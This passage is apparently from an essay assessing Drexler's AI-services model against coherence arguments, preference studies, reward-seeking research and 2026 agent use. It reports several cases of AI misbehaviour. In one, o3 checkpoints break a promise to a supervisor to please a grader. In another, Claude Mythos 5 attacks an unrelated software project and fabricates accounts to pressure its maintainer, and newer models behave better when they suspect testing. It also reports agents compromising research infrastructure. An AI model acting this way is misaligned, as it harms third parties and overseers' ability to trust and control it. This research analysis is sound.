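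A group can also have inconsistent preferences when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three AI services choose among three bridge designs by majority vote. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each service is consistent, but the group has the same circular preferences as the agent in the money pump. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

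Drexler points out that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents. Game theory also shows that rational agents can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than one they could have had. He concludes that it would be strange to expect a set of AI services to collapse into a single maximizer, though he accepts that competition could produce powerful agents out of simpler systems, as evolution did. A group that kept losing money through its voting rule would have a reason to change the rule. That pressure might be strong, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

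### Does inconsistency have to cost anything?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), disputes a different step, the claim that agents lose out unless they maximize expected utility. He examined the results cited for this claim and found that none of them shows it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns which preferences can be represented with utilities, not exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments concern the exploitation of agents whose probabilities violate the laws of probability, whatever their preferences. The complete class theorem does cover choices that are worse in some respect and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

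Thornley doubts the completeness condition. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them, and for many people, adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't change that. These people aren't indifferent, because if they were, the extra dollar would decide the choice, as it would between two jars that each hold ten dollars. They have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap can't be an expected utility maximizer.

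A money pump exists for this case. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It is willing to swap them for the album because it prefers neither. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This policy never requires it to act against its preferences, since it didn't prefer the egg alone to the album. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can reason backward from them. An agent without that knowledge or foresight might still lose the dollar, but its preferences would not be the cause.

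The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022. Thornley notes that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences have gaps.

A commenter in the EA Forum discussion of *there are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems plainly exist and that Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness. The dispute is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. Yudkowsky uses the term for any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating choice is consistent in a certain way, and several results fit that description. But Thornley seems right that none of them implies that a capable AI must have a single utility function.

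It is unclear how reassuring this is, because an agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album still prefers either one to neither. It would protect both from theft and might want money for a better safe. An AI could therefore fail to be an expected utility maximizer in Thornley's sense and still have most of the usual reasons to seek resources.

### Pressure from training

Several replies to Shah accept his logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls it technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments give reason to expect movement toward goal-directedness, even if they don't guarantee it. The research group AI Impacts reaches a similar view in *What do coherence arguments imply about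 the behavior of advanced AI?*

A stronger reply relies on training rather than the theorems. Developers train AI systems on tasks and reward the results. A system that goes around in circles or twitches gets low scores, and training removes the behavior. Training would also remove a preference for pointless trades, even though that preference is consistent with some utility function.

The pressure increases with the length of the task. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the system has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The system succeeds about 13% of the time. If it learns to notice and fix half of its mistakes, it succeeds about 37% of the time. Training on final results will therefore strongly favor systems that check their progress, find ways around obstacles and return to the plan. Someone watching such a system could predict a lot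 of its behavior by assuming that it wants to finish the task.

Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but said this conclusion rests on facts about how people build AI, not on the theorem. So the two sides disagree less about logic than about what training produces. The argument from training is good evidence that AI systems will pursue the goals of long tasks. The single-agent premise also requires goals that outlast the task, and rewarding results at the end of each task doesn't obviously create those. A system might do everything it can to finish one task and then have no goal involving the next.

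### Do models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to measure this. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders because models often favor whichever option comes first.

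They fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has a random utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the AI chooses x over y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes' mean utilities differ by one and each has a variance of 0.5, the AI should choose the one with the higher mean about 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking explains most of the AI's answers.

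The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as when the lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and the outcomes were wins by particular candidates. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

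These results count against the view that language models only repeat unconnected opinions, but they are weaker evidence that the models have goals. Mazeika and colleagues recorded what the models said they would prefer, and a model can rank a parrot above a goldfish without doing anything to get one. The forced choice also hides the kind of gap that Thornley describes, because a model with no preference still has to pick an option. The answers can also depend on how the model is asked. From many separate comparisons, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they say the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. It isn't obvious which answer the model would act on.

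The consistency might also come from the models' training text. The preferences of larger models were more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to overlapping training data. A model good at predicting what a sensible person would say would also produce few preference cycles.

The models' preferences gave mixed support to the idea that capable systems want power. The models had a moderate tendency to favor outcomes that gave an AI non-coercive power, but this didn't change with capability, and more capable models were generally more opposed to coercive power. More capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences were reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

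### Are the failures systematic or random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead of preferences. If a capable AI does something its makers didn't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be acting at random. To separate the two, they gave a model the same task many times and used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

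Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ among themselves. The share of the error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence".

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

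The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer of both random and systematic errors. As model size increased, the random share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

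In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the larger ones had learned to aim for the lowest point but still moved toward it inconsistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

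In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objected that the paper's incoherence ratio does not measure how dangerous a system is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely "incoherent" even though it hardly ever made a mistake, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. He also argued that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

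Hägele and colleagues supported their forecast with the theoretical argument that optimizers make up a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems. RobertM answered with an argument from Claude Opus 4.5 that training produces systems that write grammatical English, even though those are just as rare.

The research team conceded in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligence. The team had measured whether a model makes the same error each time it tries.

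*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that a larger share of a model's errors is random when it reasons for longer. Hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more varied mistakes, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones still had a larger random share. But a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the pattern could come from the questions and not from the models.

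The best-supported finding is that models from 2025 made less consistent errors on these tasks when they worked for longer. This limited finding should make us doubt that long-range competence arrives automatically. It is weak evidence about goals, because the researchers chose tasks with known correct answers that the models were presumably trying to reach. A system that reliably pursued a bad goal could do very well on all of them. Random errors are also easier to reduce than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder for irreversible actions, but a system can often check its work before it acts.

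Hägele and colleagues also say that they would expect systematic error to dominate if developers train a very capable model on the wrong objective.

### Reward as a goal that spreads

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The model's behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

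In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model follows its developer or its grader. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The team then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copy trained on the first set should keep the promise if it follows its developer and break it if it follows the grader.

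The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models often recognize this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the effect of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training. The effect changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, so the later versions had not just become more easily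 influenced in general.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift toward the grader was 33 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 points in versions trained to exploit flaws in tests.

This is the most direct evidence so far that training can give a model one aim that it carries from task to task. It also counts against Drexler's reassurance, in his 2019 report, that AI systems do not by default value receiving rewards. Both could be right, though, because Højmark and colleagues measured how far beliefs about the grader change a model's behavior, and their method can't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. The increase also varied between evaluations, and a released model with safety training might not behave the same way.

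Even a thorough reward-seeker might not fit the single-agent premise. One that seeks only a high score on its current task has no goal left once the task is graded, whereas one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later has a reason to plan further ahead. Højmark and colleagues also mention the extreme case of a model that tries to take over the grading process.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a theoretical reason why such an aim might spread. Its mathematical framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. For example, suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts in training. If they all come from one environment, training can strengthen a habit that works only there as often as the general strategy of working out what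 the grader rewards. If they come evenly from 100 environments, training can strengthen each environment-specific habit at most ten times, but can still strengthen the general strategy 1,000 times.

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model with the same tendency. Even if an AI is very unlikely to think about reward at the start of training, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

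Following the developer's real intentions is also a general strategy, and varied training should favor it too. Reward-seeking has the advantage only where graders reward something the developer didn't intend. Still, if the prediction is right, it matters a good deal for Drexler's model, because developers now adapt general models to many narrow roles, and those models have had the varied training that favors a general strategy for pleasing graders. A service trained for only one narrow task would have little opportunity to learn such a strategy.

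### A bounded task without bounded conduct

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went far beyond what the testers had in mind. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were off, so ordinary users would have faced a more restricted system. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

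The OpenAI hide-and-seek players seized blocks and ramps only inside their own arena, while Claude Mythos 5 acted on people and software outside its test. Its behavior is therefore much better evidence that giving a system a limited task doesn't limit what it does. It isn't evidence of a lasting goal, because the model seems to have attacked the project as a means to its assigned task and may have had no further aim.

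Drexler argues that optimization keeps a bounded system narrow. That holds for side effects, but an attack that helps complete the task raises the system's score unless something counts against it. Of Drexler's conditions, the penalty for unwanted effects on people therefore seems to matter most, since a deadline and a narrow subject would not have protected the maintainer.

When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was real and belonged to an unrelated person, the attack rate didn't fall. Asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance alone doesn't explain its behavior. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. If they attacked less because they thought they were being tested, the improvement may not extend to work that nobody checks.

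## Would developers build services when they could build agents?

Training may give an AI system aims its developers didn't intend, but they still decide what to train it for and how much freedom to allow it. Drexler expected services to supply nearly everything people wanted from advanced AI, leaving little reason to build agents with open-ended goals. The debate over this began seven years before his report, with a proposal to build no agents at all.

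### Tool AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) reviewed the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent and neglected the possibility of a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would advance.

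In Karnofsky's definitions, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. The tool then displays that action, with its likely results and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. In almost all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out. Karnofsky thought that a tool AGI could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, and that people should expect AGI to be a tool by default.

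Some people told Karnofsky that a tool would need to act in the world to gather data. He replied that it could work from a fixed set of data and list what else would be worth collecting. Others said that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky accepted that this might happen, but he thought anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety research, because using it would slow the project down. In that case, he thought the remedy would be security measures to stop the agent's launch.

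Yudkowsky answered him in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), preferring to call such a system a planning oracle that does not modify itself. The word "planning" matters because a plan can be dangerous even if the system that wrote it never acts. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the plan may call for an agent. If a company asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the company's resources, those resources include the AI, and the best plan may be to let it act.

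### Why agents might win

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more profitable and more intelligent than tools.

The argument about profit starts with the time human review takes. If review accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double its speed. People may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, players for some years added a good deal by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, Branwen says, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Customers also mostly want the outcome rather than the advice, just as people ask for directions because they want to arrive.

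The less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that a system able to act can also choose what to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug is toxic to cells. A system that receives test results in random order will need about 667, on average, to identify that dose. A system that chooses each dose after seeing the previous result can start in the middle, discard half the remaining range after each test and finish in ten tests.

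Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering, so with enough training it should never do worse than one. This assumes that the agent learns when not to act. Claude Mythos 5 had not learned this well enough when it attacked an unrelated software project during a test.

These arguments are strong against Karnofsky's proposal but weaker against Drexler's. The system that picks the doses is an agent in a weak sense, since it takes actions, but Drexler would call it a service because it has a bounded job and stops when it finds the answer. Language models also complicate the argument about learning. They acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting text that developers had collected, without choosing any of it themselves. Branwen points out that GPT-3, an early model trained this way, could still imitate agents. Developers may therefore be able to get an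 agent without training one from the start.

### Drexler's case against agents

Drexler argues that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. Economic and military competition rewards the quality, reliability and cost of that work, and he sees no reason it would require an open-ended agent that modifies itself or directs its own aims. He expects some people to build such agents out of scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition, but he considers these motives weaker.

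Drexler uses curing cancer as his test case. An earlier paper on AI safety described a hypothetical superintelligent system with this goal stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of very different jobs, including modeling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. Regulators, physicians and patients already oversee parts of it. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for one system to learn.

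Drexler also considers whether competition would force people to hand control to machines, and his answer depends on the kind of decision. Missile defense and high-frequency trading reward speed, so he expects machines to control them. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, involve higher stakes and have less clear criteria. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. A strategy that people took years to approve can still include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. He therefore expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

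Branwen and Drexler agree about trading. Chess is a more awkward case for Drexler, because human players choosing among excellent options eventually made the results worse. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. A government choosing between a hospital and a railway needs someone to decide what matters, and better analysis doesn't settle that. People therefore have the strongest reason to keep a decision for themselves when its aim is in dispute, and less reason when everyone involved wants the same measurable thing, such as profit.

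Drexler's argument also weakens as AI gets faster. Suppose a company's directors spend one day each quarter choosing a plan that takes 90 days to carry out. Their deliberation adds about 1% to the time the work takes. If AI systems can carry out the plan 50 times as fast, the work takes 1.8 days, and the same day of deliberation adds more than 50%. The directors could approve longer plans to avoid the delay, but that would give the AI systems more discretion.

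### Can developers divide the work?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing his objections. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo 2019), he agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

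Ngo's example was his own review of Drexler's ideas. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of those ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and background knowledge, and which kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how a service that understands ideas could pass this impression to a service that writes essays. A trained system might learn to divide the work among its own parts, but people might not understand what each part did. Ngo argued that requiring each part to have a known job would make a system uncompetitive, but that without this requirement we could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

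Rohin Shah, who had criticized the argument from consistency to goals, reached a similar view in his summary of Drexler's report. He expected services to come first, because systems assembled from separate parts tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But in computer vision and language processing, developers had later gotten better results by training one system to do the whole job, from raw input to final result. Once someone could build a single general agent, Shah expected it to outperform a collection of services at most tasks.

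Ngo also gave an economic reason to combine services. People use much the same mental faculties for most of their work. If many services also needed similar faculties, a single system could supply them more efficiently. A system that could also pick up new tasks quickly, without retraining, would be better still, and it would look a lot like an AGI.

A system made of services might still be given an open-ended goal. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice or on another AI's implementation of it. The company would have no reason to keep her and might tell the combined system to "maximise shareholder value". Drexler's exception for leaders who are forced out seems to cover this case, since shareholders can replace a chief executive. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this scenario would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In his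 own report, Drexler writes that agents built to maximize money would present "particularly difficult problems".

Another objection was about timing. Drexler hoped people would use superintelligent services to prepare for dangerous agents. In the discussion under Shah's summary of Drexler, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, asked why nobody would assemble an agent from the services as soon as they were available. A planning service, for example, would write plans for people to read and approve, but someone in a hurry could change it to write plans for machines to carry out directly. Dai suspected that Drexler expected a delay because he thought agents would require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

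### The record to late 2026

| What Drexler expected in 2019 | What had happened by late 2026 | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized systems do specialized jobs | General models do many of them | Leaves the idea of a service intact but removes some safeguards |
| Developers automate AI research one task at a time | Right so far | Supports it |
| General agents add little value | Wrong about demand; unsettled for open-ended goals | Depends on how much discretion customers give |
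| Systems improve through separate development | Mostly right, with some learning in use | Weakens testing |
| Leaders keep strategic decisions | Right so far in software and AI research | Supports it |
| Advanced services arrive well before capable agents | Looks wrong | Serious for his safety plan |

As Drexler acknowledged in 2023, general language models now do many of the jobs, including translation, that he had expected separate systems to do. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report, says the report's main problem was that it neglected foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular uses. Its author had come away from the report picturing developers training a new model from scratch for every task in the economy.

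Ngo's point about shared faculties helps explain why this didn't happen. Suppose it costs 100 units to train a model in language and general knowledge, and one more unit to adapt it to a job. Fifty separate models would cost 5,050 units, while one shared model with fifty adaptations would cost 150. Drexler had made much the same argument about self-driving cars, which can share the cost of learning across a fleet, but he didn't extend it far enough across different jobs.

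This error barely weakens the central idea, because a client who uses a general model to translate a contract still gets a bounded result for a bounded task. It weakens Drexler's methods of control more. One of them was to limit the knowledge a component contains, but a general model that translates contracts may also contain the knowledge needed to break into a computer.

Drexler's best forecast was about automated research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In May, the research organization's agents were still running for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, the organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

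OpenAI updated its measurements in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users.

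These are shares of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Agents can also succeed at many separate tasks yet rarely complete a whole project. If a project needed four tasks of two to four hours, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would complete all four unaided about 4% of the time. At March's rate, the figure would have been about 0.3%. People therefore still have a lot to do, but their share of the work could shrink quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

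The uneven results fit Drexler's account of gradual automation, but the tools differ from those he described. In his chapter on biomedical research he wrote that agents are "products, not development tools", whereas at OpenAI general coding agents have become the development tools. These agents help people build the next model rather than rewriting themselves, so improvement still takes the form he described. This doesn't settle whether such improvement lets one developer pull far ahead.

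People wanted agents much more than Drexler had expected. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of OpenAI's Codex, which can inspect files, run commands and complete multi-step tasks. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Within OpenAI, Codex largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. This resembles the contest between tools and agents that Branwen described, since ChatGPT mainly answers questions while Codex carries out tasks.

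Users also delegated longer jobs. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start of the year and June. More than a tenth of all users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. By late 2026, consumers could also use personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which act through their users' own accounts. Yudkowsky and Soares had written in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that developers were trying to build agents because it made business sense and their users wanted them.

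Most of this doesn't contradict Drexler's strict claim, which concerned agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. A Codex agent that fixes a program and stops still counts as a service. But he expected little demand for open-ended agents because he thought separate services could do the same work as well or better, and customers have shown they value a single system that can handle a whole job.

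Developers still make most improvements centrally, by training and releasing a new version of a model. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the system around the model can change. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users used "skills", shareable instructions for complex workflows. An agent can also keep notes and use feedback during a long task. In 2019, Shah objected that a system with external memory might go on learning or planning after training had ended. Tests done before release don't show how a model will behave with a year of accumulated notes.

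Development has also been less contained than Drexler expected when he argued that basic research could run with little human intervention. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. People could stop the process, as Drexler's model requires, but they did so only after agents had compromised the laboratory's infrastructure. This counts against the model more than the use of skills does, because Drexler relied on development being where people could safely examine new systems.

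So far, people have mostly kept strategic decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) likewise reports that in November the company considered humans still central to AI development.

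High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, but that share may understate its importance, because a decision to abandon a project may take only one sentence. The evidence also comes from programmers and AI researchers at a time when their agents often needed help. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September analysis involved at least one human intervention. These figures therefore don't test Drexler's forecast that leaders would keep control even when AI could make excellent decisions on its own.

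The same general models now provide both services and agents. A customer can ask a model to translate a contract, then give it access to software and ask it to negotiate the next one. Developers didn't need a separate breakthrough to get from one use to the other, so Dai's objection has held up well. Nobody has yet built the fully self-modifying agent that worried Drexler most, and services could still help people prepare for it. But there is little sign of the long head start over agents that he hoped services would have, and this is his most damaging mistake.

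### An agent with months of discretion

A service has to be bounded, but Drexler's definition doesn't limit how large the bounds can be. An owner could give an agent a $50,000 budget and ask it to make as much money as possible running an online shop for six months. The job is bounded in time and spending, but it still gives the agent reasons to acquire customers, guard its access to the shop's accounts and avoid interruption, at least until the six months are over.

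The owner could divide the job into 26 weekly tasks and review a report on each one. The agent would then have less room to pursue a plan she disliked, provided she read and understood the reports and was willing to say no. The reviews would also take away some of the agent's value to her, since she probably hired it to avoid doing this work.

Ngo expected the same difficulty with an "overseer" that assigns work to many other services. Its own assignments might need to be very long, because it would have to carry out complex plans and monitor the results. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which would again raise the question of whether a divided system could compete.

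The evidence from Codex and OpenAI's research concerns jobs that would take a person hours or days, so we can infer little from it about agents that act at their own discretion for months. Personal agents may be more informative. Someone who asks an agent to look after her email has given it a job with no natural end, even if each message is a small task. Whether that agent remains a service depends on what it may do without asking her and whether she still checks what it does.

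## Can many limited systems together match one general system?

Ngo and Shah expected a single general agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, however, hypothesize that general capability may first appear in a network of AI systems, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI. Drexler recommended services partly because he thought people could keep control of them, but a patchwork AGI might arise unplanned from agents that companies had built for other purposes.

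### How a network could become general

The hypothesis starts from the unevenness of AI skills. In late 2025, models could answer doctoral-level questions but made mistakes on easy ones, and most could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. OpenAI's research agents show that the three-hour limit is out of date, but their success still varies widely by type of task.

An agent's skills also depend on the tools and scaffolding added to its model. One agent may be able to search the web, while another can run code. Scaffolding is the software and instructions that guide the model through the steps of a job. Scaffolding that makes an agent good at tax returns may make it worse at other work, so two agents built on the same model can have different specialties.

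An orchestrator agent could combine these specialists by dividing up a job and sending each part to the agent best equipped for it. This requires a common way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues point to two existing standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and suggest that such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse, but if it becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than safety measures. Agents might also manage without an orchestrator by finding one another in directories and buying the skills they lack.

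Tomašev and colleagues also argue that the best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will keep using cheaper specialists. Suppose a general model costs $1 per task and always succeeds, while a specialist costs 5 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. A company that tries the specialist first and passes its failures to the general model pays 15 cents per task on average. It saves money only if it can detect those failures cheaply.

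This is a good reason to expect many systems, but a weaker reason to expect a patchwork AGI. The patchwork hypothesis requires a network that can do things its best member can't. In the example, the general model could do every task by itself, and the specialists only make the work cheaper.

### Four agents and a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial analysis report:

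1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B for data. B searches for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the market news to analyze trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

No agent in the group could have produced the report alone, but only because each lacked a tool. If Agent A's developer gave it a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code, it could try the whole job.

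A better reason to divide the work is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose the report requires reading 40 filings of 50,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), and each agent can hold 200,000 tokens. One agent could hold only four filings at a time. Ten agents could read four filings each and summarize each filing in 2,000 tokens. The orchestrator could then hold all 40 summaries, which would total 80,000 tokens. But it would miss anything the summaries left out, such as a footnote in one filing that matters only because of a footnote in another. Ngo had a similar worry about passing an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from one service to another.

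### Recognizing a general network

Testers can judge whether a single system is an AGI by giving it standard tests. For a network of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose checking whether it routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, and whether those tasks span a wide enough range of thinking to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for "intelligence cores", stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Their safety proposals, for controlled markets in which agents trade, rely partly on this monitoring.

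The test is hard to apply. An agent that can't solve a problem in an hour might solve it in a week, so the result depends on how much time and which tools testers allow it. Nobody has said how wide the range of work must be either. If researchers set the threshold at 90 out of 100 kinds of work, a network that went from 86 to 88 to 91 over three months would pass in the third month, even though nothing important had happened that month.

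The change could also be sudden. A better orchestrator might increase the kinds of work a network can do from 70 to 95 without any developer releasing a new model. Developers who had tested each agent before release would have no reason to test it again. A network might also hire people to supply some of the missing skills. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if those people did narrow or physical jobs and the network set the objectives.

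### Intelligence as a social product

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the broader claim that the picture of a single enormous mind is "almost certainly wrong" and that intelligence has always grown through social organization. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions of agents that can copy themselves, divide a task and recombine the results.

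The history is good evidence that groups of people can achieve more than individuals. It is weaker evidence about machines, because people had few alternatives to pooling their knowledge by talking and writing. Nobody could enlarge a scribe's brain or copy his memories into a colleague, but developers can build a larger model and train it on much of what people have written. Evans and colleagues describe language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social cognition. That training also means that one model can hold knowledge that used to require a society.

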